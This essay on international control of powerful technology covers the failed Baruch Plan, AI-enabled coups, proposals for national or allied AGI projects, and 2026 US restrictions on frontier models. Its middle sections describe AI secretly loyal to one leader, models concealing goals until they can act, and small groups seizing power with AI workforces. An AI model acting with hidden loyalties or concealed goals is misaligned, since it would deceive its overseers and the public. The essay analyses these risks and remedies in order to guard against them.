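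Gromyko denied that he was relying on each country to punish itself. N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported him saying in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but also that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Another press report, *Soviet's Proposal*, includes the reply of the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, who listed earlier weapons bans that had failed. Gromyko's best precedent was the ban on poison gas, which had no inspectors and which the main powers mostly observed against each other in the Second World War. But those powers had kept their stocks of gas and knew that the others could retaliate, so the precedent is better support for promising not to use a weapon than for destroying one's entire stock of it.

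Neither side may have expected to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the American administration was negotiating only for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union wanted both propaganda and information about the American programme. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, paid close attention to the talks without necessarily believing an agreement was possible or even desirable.

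The Atomic Energy Commission voted on 30 December 1946. Ten members supported a report based on the American plan, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report still had to go to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The vote overshadowed a Soviet concession, which Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. Gromyko accepted that the inspection body could make day-to-day decisions by majority, and refused only to give up the veto over punishment. Wu suggests that the Americans may have missed an opportunity to bargain here, though the two sides also disagreed about ownership and about when the bombs would be eliminated. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

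### Whether the authority would have served the United States

In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals sought a "position of monopoly" for one country, according to the *Security Council Official Records* (1947). The voting figures support his suspicion. The commission voted ten to nothing for the plan, and the General Assembly endorsed it in 1948 by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. Those 40 votes were 80% of the 50 members present, so the Soviet side would have lost even under a rule that required three quarters of everyone present. The other four permanent members of the Security Council all supported the plan.

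Canada and the Netherlands had their own reasons to fear atomic war, and both tried to narrow the disagreement, so the majority was not necessarily taking orders from Washington. But a government that expects to lose every important vote has little reason to care why the others vote against it. The Soviet fear of foreign inspectors also had some basis. John McCloy, a member of Acheson's committee, had wondered whether the plan could be used to change Russia's closed society, though Acheson discouraged the idea.

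Baruch replied that every treaty takes away some sovereignty, that countries sign treaties freely, and that he wanted to remove the veto only in atomic matters. Wu describes the protections against abuse by the agency that the commission's majority added in 1947. The agency would hold its property in trust for the members. The treaty would fix how plants and stockpiles were distributed, so that officials couldn't shift them towards a favoured country. Some searches would require a warrant.

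These limits on the agency's staff were sensible, but they did little to restrain a majority of governments deciding whom to punish. A higher voting threshold could have done so, but protecting a bloc with 6 of 46 votes would have required a threshold above 87%, which would have given that bloc a veto. Any rule strong enough to protect the Soviet Union from an unfair majority would also have let it block a fair punishment. The American reply did not solve this problem, and it is hard to see how any reply could have.

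### Who gives up its advantage first

Each side wanted the other to take the first large risk. Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States shouldn't "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world couldn't arm against it. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were working, while the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's, as one of its first tasks. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process without losing much.

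The consultants had also wanted to begin with raw materials, for the practical reason that no other control would work unless these were controlled. But in this order, the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners where its mines and industry were while the United States could still bomb them. Under the majority's report, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had just outvoted the Soviet Union ten to nothing, would also have decided when each stage was complete and the next could begin, and therefore when the United States had to disarm.

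The American worry was reasonable too. Vannevar Bush, the government's wartime head of scientific research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Sharing secrets was also a problem because it could not be undone. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might cut as much as a year from another country's five-year bomb programme. The Soviet side could similarly object that American engineers would still know how to build bombs after the United States destroyed the ones it had.

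The two sides might have reduced the risk by taking smaller steps in turn. An American plan of December 1945 had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But the two sides had very different things to trade. The United States could have given up its bombs a few at a time, but the Soviet Union could not make the location of a mine or factory secret again once inspectors had seen it. The United States also made agreement harder by testing atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific less than a month after the talks opened, and by never specifying what would have to happen before it disarmed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail.

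### The treaty that came instead

Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes it as a much weaker body that carried out "partial measures". The IAEA promotes civilian atomic energy and inspects nuclear sites, but it doesn't own the mines or run the reactors.

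The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave these inspectors their main job. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection. In return, the five promise to pursue negotiations on disarmament, with no deadline. A member can leave with three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

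The governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency votes without a veto, but when it finds a violation it can do little more than report the country to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Gromyko accepted a division close to this in December 1946. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also relies on inspection of nationally owned plants, which the American consultants had thought hopeless. They were partly right, since Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until it lost the Gulf War in 1991. But President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and half a century later the number was nine. American and Soviet pressure on allies deserves some of the credit, so the record shows that a regime can achieve a good deal without owning the technology, though not that inspection works by itself.

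Whether Baruch's plan would have concentrated power less than the treaty did depends on how far the plan had got. If completed, it would have been the more equal arrangement for the power that matters most, the power to destroy cities. No government would legally have owned a bomb. The Authority would have held all the material for making one, and it could have cut off a country's reactor fuel, which would have mattered a great deal if the world had come to depend on atomic electricity. But the consultants gave it no stock of bombs. The treaty left the power to destroy cities with five governments, and in practice with the few people in each who can order a launch. It is also hard to change, because any amendment needs the approval of all five.

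If the plan had stalled halfway, the result would have been worse than either completing it or never starting it, because other countries would have had their mines and reactors under international control while the United States kept its bombs. The Soviet Union had good reason to fear this. It ended the American monopoly in 1949 by testing its own bomb. During the arms race, the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

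### Lessons for AI, and where the comparison fails

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from the episode. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, the only country with the bomb, had made it official policy to give up its monopoly to an international body under certain conditions. Ideas that normally look naive can gain support quickly when a technology is frightening enough and ordinary politics seems to have failed. But that support may be shallow. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began to favor cooperation after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him win concessions from the Soviet Union. Zaidi and Dafoe think a plan may need pragmatic supporters like Byrnes, even though they can change their minds again.

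They also found more muddle than strategy in the drafting of the American plan. One group wrote it, and a second group, which distrusted the first, rewrote it, perhaps partly because Baruch wanted to be seen as its author. People who want an authority for AI might therefore worry about who will present their plan as well as what is in it.

*Cold War to Code War*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, treats the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit. Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, which fits the later history of the IAEA well. But this is only one case, and two former allies were becoming enemies at the time, which might have defeated even a much better plan. Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to learn from how people made decisions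 at the time and to put less weight on the outcome.

AI differs from atomic energy in ways that mostly make a single authority harder to create. Governments owned the atomic programmes of the 1940s and could offer to hand them over. Private companies develop most AI, so a government would first have to take control of them, which would concentrate power at home before any of it passed to an international body. Commercial value also creates resistance to a single authority. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, yet mining companies still helped weaken the plan. By 2021, when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote, AI was already a major commercial technology used around the world.

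Software is also much easier to copy than a uranium plant. The consultants' scheme was workable in theory because a bomb required ore and a mine is hard to hide, whereas a trained AI model fits on portable storage. The nearest equivalent of uranium is specialised AI chips, which inspectors could count. Copying would weaken the geographical safeguard too. If every member held a copy of the Authority's best model, a government that seized its copy would gain no immediate lead, but it could keep improving the model in secret, and the country with the most computing power would probably improve it fastest.

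Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI, which may matter most for whether countries would join. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating after an attack, so the Soviet Union could refuse the plan, build its own bomb and become secure. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which a lead in AI stops being useful. A country that is behind might therefore never catch up, which gives it a stronger reason to accept a shared authority than the Soviet Union had. For the same reason, the leading country would have more to lose by offering one.

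## National control of frontier AI and the risk of a seizure of power

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb under certain conditions. A country that built AGI first might never have reason to make a similar offer. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AGI and World Government* that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice, without a treaty or a vote and possibly without a war. Inside the leading country, the same technology could let a small group take power from everyone else.

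### How a national project could come to govern the world

The argument starts from the governing board's power to decide whose instructions the AI follows, including in cases that its written rules don't cover. If developers can make an AI follow such rules reliably, the board will control the project's AGI and whatever that AGI builds.

An intelligence explosion would extend the board's control far beyond the project. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that a project with superintelligence might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army very quickly, and hold back its rivals by sabotage, persuasion or force. They admit this is speculative. The board might give its power away, for example by publishing the models, but nobody could make it do so, and in that sense it would govern the world.

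The likelihood of a seizure of power depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed matters because it makes a short lead larger. If AI research speeds up tenfold, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress. Duration matters because rivals can catch up if progress stalls after a few months. Concentration matters because other countries can stop a project that still depends on them, for example for chips from Taiwan or chipmaking machines from the Netherlands.

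World government becomes most likely when all three are high. A very fast explosion that relied on foreign suppliers would give those suppliers a say in what happened next. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody can rule out the combination, but they don't estimate how likely it is. The possibility is enough to justify planning for it, but doesn't make it the expected outcome.

Of the possible builders of frontier AI, a private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can take it over. That does little to ease worries about concentrated power, since a takeover would give the same systems to people who already have an army. If the government is going to step in anyway, MacAskill and Hadshar would rather it led the project from the start than seized it in a hurry, without allies. They also point out that company boards weren't designed to govern a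 country, and that a chief executive with AGI might outwit or ignore the board. They hold these views weakly and don't claim that a government project would be better overall.

Other countries could still restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain until it shared the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure, because it would have more military force and might include the whole supply chain. It would therefore have a better chance of ruling everyone outside it, although it would also offer better protection against one-person rule within the project. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that frightened outsiders would steal the model, neglect safety or attack. They want the project to credibly promise outsiders large benefits and respect for their sovereignty, but it is hard to see how that promise could be credible once no one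 was strong enough to enforce it.

### Why rulers have needed helpers

In August 1991 the heads of the Soviet army, the KGB and the interior ministry tried to seize power. They formally commanded millions of armed men, but elite troops never stormed the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier in Beijing, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against demonstrators, and the army went in under other commanders. Refusal by soldiers doesn't always save people, but anyone planning to seize power has had to worry about it.

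The more people plotters need, the more they have to worry that someone will refuse or raise the alarm. If they need a hundred officers, and each has an independent 3% chance of doing so, the plot has about a 5% chance of holding together. If they need only five, it has about an 86% chance. Real officers watch one another and tend to act together, so the true figures would differ, but needing fewer people would still make the plot safer for the plotters.

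Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, concludes that if machines can do the work of the people who help carry out a coup, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power, including in an established democracy. The need for helpers has also restrained rulers after they took power, since workers could strike and officials could stall. A ruler with an AI workforce could ignore strikes and stalling, and even discard the allies who had helped with the coup.

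Davidson and colleagues identify three new risk factors, and the most obvious is an AI workforce that is loyal to whoever leads an institution. They don't expect this to happen by default, because soldiers, lawyers and journalists would scrutinise a robot army. They worry more about hurried compromises. In one scenario, tension with a rival country leads officials to buy military robots quickly. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. Some of the robots would carry out an illegal order, even though no one was planning a coup when the officials bought them.

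An AI might also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve the public. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects pose the greatest danger here, especially if they have already replaced their staff with obedient AI, leaving nobody who might notice. Researchers have built experimental models that conceal their goals until they can act on them. This shows that concealment is possible, but not how well it would survive serious testing. Detection would be hardest if the developer's technology was far ahead of the testers' own.

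The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems for themselves, citing security, and use them to design weapons, break into computer networks or plan a political strategy. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI as capable as top experts. Its owners wouldn't have to defeat a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

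This complicates the claim that a private company is unlikely to become a world government. The state's superior force restrains a company only while the state controls that force. If the company built the state's military AI and the AI was secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would be relying on the chief executive's machines for protection. If the country was already far ahead of the others, whoever took it over might go on to dominate the world.

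### Remedies, and who could remove them

Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and to let several independent groups test whether the systems comply. They also want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and to secure them against the developers' own senior executives as well as outside thieves. To prevent a small group from having a monopoly, they want developers to give several independent parties access to their most capable systems.

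Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. They also want technical experts in the legislature as well as the executive, because legislators who can't understand a system can't check the officials who run it. They advise governments against a centralised AI project unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

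A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might first remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is a real danger, but they argue that one person can't remove all of them. For example, a supplier can build its terms of service into the software, and a legislature can keep asking questions. Davidson and colleagues add that some leaders might consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, so safeguards could keep them from considering it at all. This seems right for opportunists, but such deterrence gives little protection against someone determined. The argument also assumes that people adopt the safeguards early, before the powerful know who would benefit from their absence.

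Each additional party with access to a capable system is another check on the developer, but it might also misuse the system or let someone steal it. Davidson and colleagues ask for access for several independent stakeholders rather than for everyone. A model that can help a general plan a coup can probably also help a criminal attack a hospital, so the best number of recipients depends on whether coups or criminal attacks are the greater danger.

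### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines how merging the West's AGI projects would change how hard developers race, who has power over them, and how easily someone could steal their work.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps by less than it seems. Teams within one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies inspect their rivals' products for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer systems if customers want them and can recognise them.

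A single project could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power might increase its lead, and a longer lead would make it easier to slow down when AI development became dangerous. But China might pool its own resources in response, or blockade Taiwan to try to slow the Americans. A single project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the project as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to stop when they most needed to.

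A single project could be more secure, because it would have a government's resources and fewer separate systems to defend. But it would also be a more tempting target, and attackers might come earlier. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. Forethought guesses that a merger would do more to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has both the skill and the motive to keep trying.

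Forethought opposes a merger mainly because it would concentrate power within the West. Careful design could reduce the danger. For example, many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying politicians or investing in media companies. But Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring such limits. It concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" and that anyone very confident of the opposite is mistaken.

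Forethought is not very confident in its conclusion and lists several ways it could be wrong. Perhaps only a single project can be made secure. Regulation may fail to restrain competing companies, or a lack of chips may keep China from speeding up. The conclusion also depends on how one weighs the dangers. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, which it says is lower than many others' estimates. A reader who puts it at 50%, and who thinks a single project would be noticeably more careful, could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still prefer the merger.

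Some people skip this argument because they expect training costs to rise until only one project can pay, which would force the projects to merge. Forethought responds with an example. Suppose training an AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion. Two projects that split the market evenly would each take in $125 billion and make a profit. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one, and competition law discourages a monopoly.

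The other common reason to expect a single project is that the leader might pull so far ahead that its rivals can no longer compete. To prevent this, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell competitors any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power behind its best one, where "effective" means adjusted for better algorithms. Rivals could then never fall further behind than that. The rule would need a regulator who knew what the leader had trained and dared to enforce it against the country's most powerful company.

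Forethought expects more difference between a good and a bad single project than between one project and several, so it doesn't treat the number of projects as the main thing to get right. Some of its suggestions combine the two approaches. In one, a shared body would only train the basic model and test its safety, and private companies would do the rest. In another, several companies would stay independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

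### The case for a national project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Competition also makes companies' safety promises unreliable. In 2025, Anthropic's policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping and keep to it, because no domestic rival would benefit from the pause.

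The people most likely to start a national project are those who want to win a race against a foreign rival. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Hastings-Woodhouse advises such a project to stay willing to give up speed if the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely in time. This is sensible, but following it would require the project's leaders to abandon the goal they were funded to pursue.

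The US government might need few legal steps to take control of frontier AI. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the supply of essential materials and compel companies to accept defence contracts. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government might use it to take up so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, without nationalising any company. Lawyers disagree about whether the act would allow this without involving Congress or the courts.

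Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable, but proposes safeguards in case one happens. Technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever computing power rose by a set amount, and whenever the model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Even a junior engineer could halt a training run, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line. Extending the halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the president could also order a stop.

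Starting again would be harder. The technical teams would have to give a board of experts a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. They would need one before training began, after its first stage, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it access to new systems. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each time, and Congress would give the board legal authority to refuse. Since nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models far more capable than those of 2025, Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

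Letting many people stop the project and few restart it is wise, because a mistaken pause is usually easier to repair than a catastrophe. But most of these safeguards protect better against accidents and loss of control over the AI than against people who want to misuse it. The project should have a plan for "internal power grabs", among other emergencies, but that plan would belong to one of the project's own divisions. A board with authority from Congress is a stronger check, as long as the president can't replace its members or ignore its votes. American policy in 2026 raised the question of whether an executive will accept limits that Congress never wrote into law, even without a national project.

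### American control over releases in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, set up a procedure for the government to get early access to frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide how capable at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test. Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

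Companies take part voluntarily, and the order states that it authorises no licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to join. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, was concerned that the order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided the ordinary rulemaking process.

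Ten days after the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department used that discretion to send Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. They returned nineteen days later, on July 1 (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

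The two sides disagree about what justified this. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no details, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right. According to the think tank CEPA, the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable before its release.

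According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department didn't publish its legal reasoning, but it probably relied on rules that treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. Those rules fit a stolen copy of the weights better than a customer in Paris typing a question, because in the customer's case the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. An essay from the Harvard Law Review also finds the fit strained. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, according to War on the Rocks, but by then the models had been off for eleven days.

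On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration approved a wider launch in early July. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will hardly feel free to refuse such a request.

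Two episodes are not many, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models. Still, Conner's description seems fair for as long as companies believe the threat is real. In one respect the arrangement gives the executive more power than ordinary licensing would. A licence applicant usually knows the standard it has to meet and can appeal if the agency turns it down, whereas here the standard is secret. TMD's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reported that the administration finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, and that only the companies taking part know the details. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with other governments, according to Conner's (2026) *The Many Open Questions* in Lawfare.

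Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that, before an election, counts the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but leaves out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but nobody outside the process could easily find out if it did. When the export order came, Anthropic was already in court against the administration, which had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by celebrating the Pentagon's earlier decision to expel the company. Conner accepts that the order may still have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued it.

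The dispute is relevant to the remedies that Davidson and colleagues propose. They want several firms to supply military AI and to write limits on misuse into their contracts. A supplier that expects to be punished for bargaining will find it hard to insist on limits, even if it has many competitors. Competition may even weaken the suppliers' position if the government can choose the most compliant one.

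### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, promised to monitor their models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent auditor checks it again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

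Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standard they apply. A company could therefore pick a friendly auditor and still comply with the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could eventually fill this gap. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. The committee's importance would depend on who appointed its members and whether they could overrule anyone.

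The accord will be a modest check on private power if the companies carry it out honestly, because outside auditors and a board committee will make it harder for a chief executive to misuse a model unnoticed. But all four layers apply to companies. None limits what a president may ask a company to do, and the public won't learn from them why the government has delayed a model.

### One government as gatekeeper for the world

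People outside the United States had no part in any of these decisions. The Soviet Union at least had a vote on the American atomic plan, though it could expect to lose. In June 2026 foreigners lost access to two of the world's most capable models because of a letter to an American company. The order made no exception for the British, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards.

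Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans shouldn't interpret the cutoff as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The evidence mostly supports that view, since Americans lost the models too and the dispute was about a security flaw. But a government with this power could also cut off foreigners deliberately. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI sees a broader shift in which decisions about who may use frontier models move out of open politics.

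Allied governments have mostly asked to be included. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, who wants trusted partners to help set the controls instead of having them imposed. In late June the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting Europeans' access to frontier models. Neither response gives these governments a vote on the controls. They have some leverage, because American companies want foreign customers and the chip supply chain runs through several countries. But the president has rejected global rules for AI, so they would have to bargain for access one government at a time.

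The American government's control covers only models that American companies keep on their own servers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once they are released, and that Chinese developers have no reason to seek Washington's approval. The best downloadable model is about three months behind the leaders, so the government can delay the rest of the world's access to a given level of capability by months at most. The delay could be longer if the gap widened, as it might in an intelligence explosion, when an extra month of early access would also be worth much more.

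The government is still some way from running an AGI project, let alone a world government. It doesn't own the models, several companies compete to build them, and each keeps its own copies. But the early-access scheme gives officials up to a month with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. A presidential memorandum of June 5 also directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. Broad availability is safer than reserving the models for a few officials, provided the models obey the law when it conflicts with an order. The memorandum calls for AI that operates "in accordance with applicable laws" and is "steerable", but those phrases don't specify whose steering should prevail.

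A later president could cancel the order as easily as Trump cancelled President Biden's AI order in January 2025. The power to send another letter like the one of June 12 would remain unless a court or Congress took it away. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and open process. Conner would add a right of appeal to the courts and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the president. Such a law would protect American companies from arbitrary treatment and might indirectly help foreign users by making the rules predictable, but the United States would still decide alone which models to block.

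## "Intelsat for AGI": a joint project of allied democracies

The United States could share control of AGI with its allies and still make most of the decisions. William MacAskill proposed such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty attached. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that giving allies real influence over only a few decisions would bring most of the benefit, so the United States could run the project day to day. MacAskill took the model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

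### How Intelsat shared control

In the early 1960s the United States was well ahead in communications satellites and could have built a network alone. The telephone company AT&T was planning one, mainly for the profitable routes between rich countries. The government also wanted to reach poor countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, and it thought a joint organisation would win more goodwill than an American one. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States chose to share the system before other governments had put serious pressure on it to do so.

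In August 1964, the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements to set up Intelsat. Members invested in the satellites and earned a return. Each member's investment share and votes depended on its expected use of the network, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1%, partly because the estimate included long domestic calls to places such as Hawaii. New members would reduce everyone's share, but the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

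Fourteen kinds of important decision required the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members still disagreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

The allies accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would put Europe in a stronger position at the next negotiation. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share at 40% and took management of the system away from Comsat, a private company that Congress had created to run it. Intelsat had already covered every inhabited continent in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. Regional satellites and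 fibre-optic cables later took much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes agree to give up control. But a satellite network couldn't have helped the United States overpower Europe, and the American lead shrank. An intelligence explosion might widen the lead instead, and Forethought accepts that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Intelsat's members could also switch to other systems when it no longer suited them, whereas MacAskill's plan would restrict efforts to build a rival.

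### What MacAskill proposes

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join. China could become an ordinary member but not a founder, since he presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one.

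Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Under the draft treaty, nobody in a member country could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model without the project's approval, and inspectors would check that approved models couldn't automate much AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. It would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it worthwhile because a project far ahead of its rivals could stop at dangerous moments without being overtaken.

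Countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

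A simple majority would settle most matters. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include the choice of company, the basic rules the AI must follow, the release of models, the punishment of violations and changes to the treaty. The arrangement would be interim, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came first.

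Non-member countries would count as in good standing if they trained no frontier models without permission. Those countries would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut other non-members off from AI-related trade.

### Why democracies, fixed votes and interim terms

If the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, its founders need to keep any one person from ruling it. Several governments can restrain one another, and MacAskill argues that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to be one, the chance that at least six did, enough to satisfy the founders' rule for major decisions, would be about 1 in 16,000. The true chance would be higher because political moods spread between countries.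 The United States can make ordinary decisions alone, so for those the chance would still be 10%.

Forethought gives three reasons to prefer a coalition of democracies to a project in which the whole world votes. First, the United States is unlikely to accept a world vote, and pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. Second, moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people increases the number of people represented by eight orders of magnitude, while including all of humanity adds only about two more. The third and most controversial reason is that a world vote might favour authoritarian government. In a survey of 24 countries that Forethought cites, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project.

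Counting in orders of magnitude makes some sense for the diversity of moral views, since the billionth voter adds fewer new ideas than the second. But it is a poor measure of fairness, because it makes the exclusion of more than seven billion people look like a small loss. The survey is also weak support, because nearly a third of people is still a lot, and opinions about strong leaders don't determine how a country's courts and elections work. Since the United States would hold 52% of the votes, American politics would matter much more than the average opinion among members.

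The case for fixed, weighted votes is more practical. They avoid the distortions of one vote per country or per person, and weighting attracts powerful countries. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which governs deep-sea mining. Its developing members apparently refused weighted votes, and the United States stayed out. At the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes are weighted and rule changes need 85% of the vote. Only the United States can block a change alone, and developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes.

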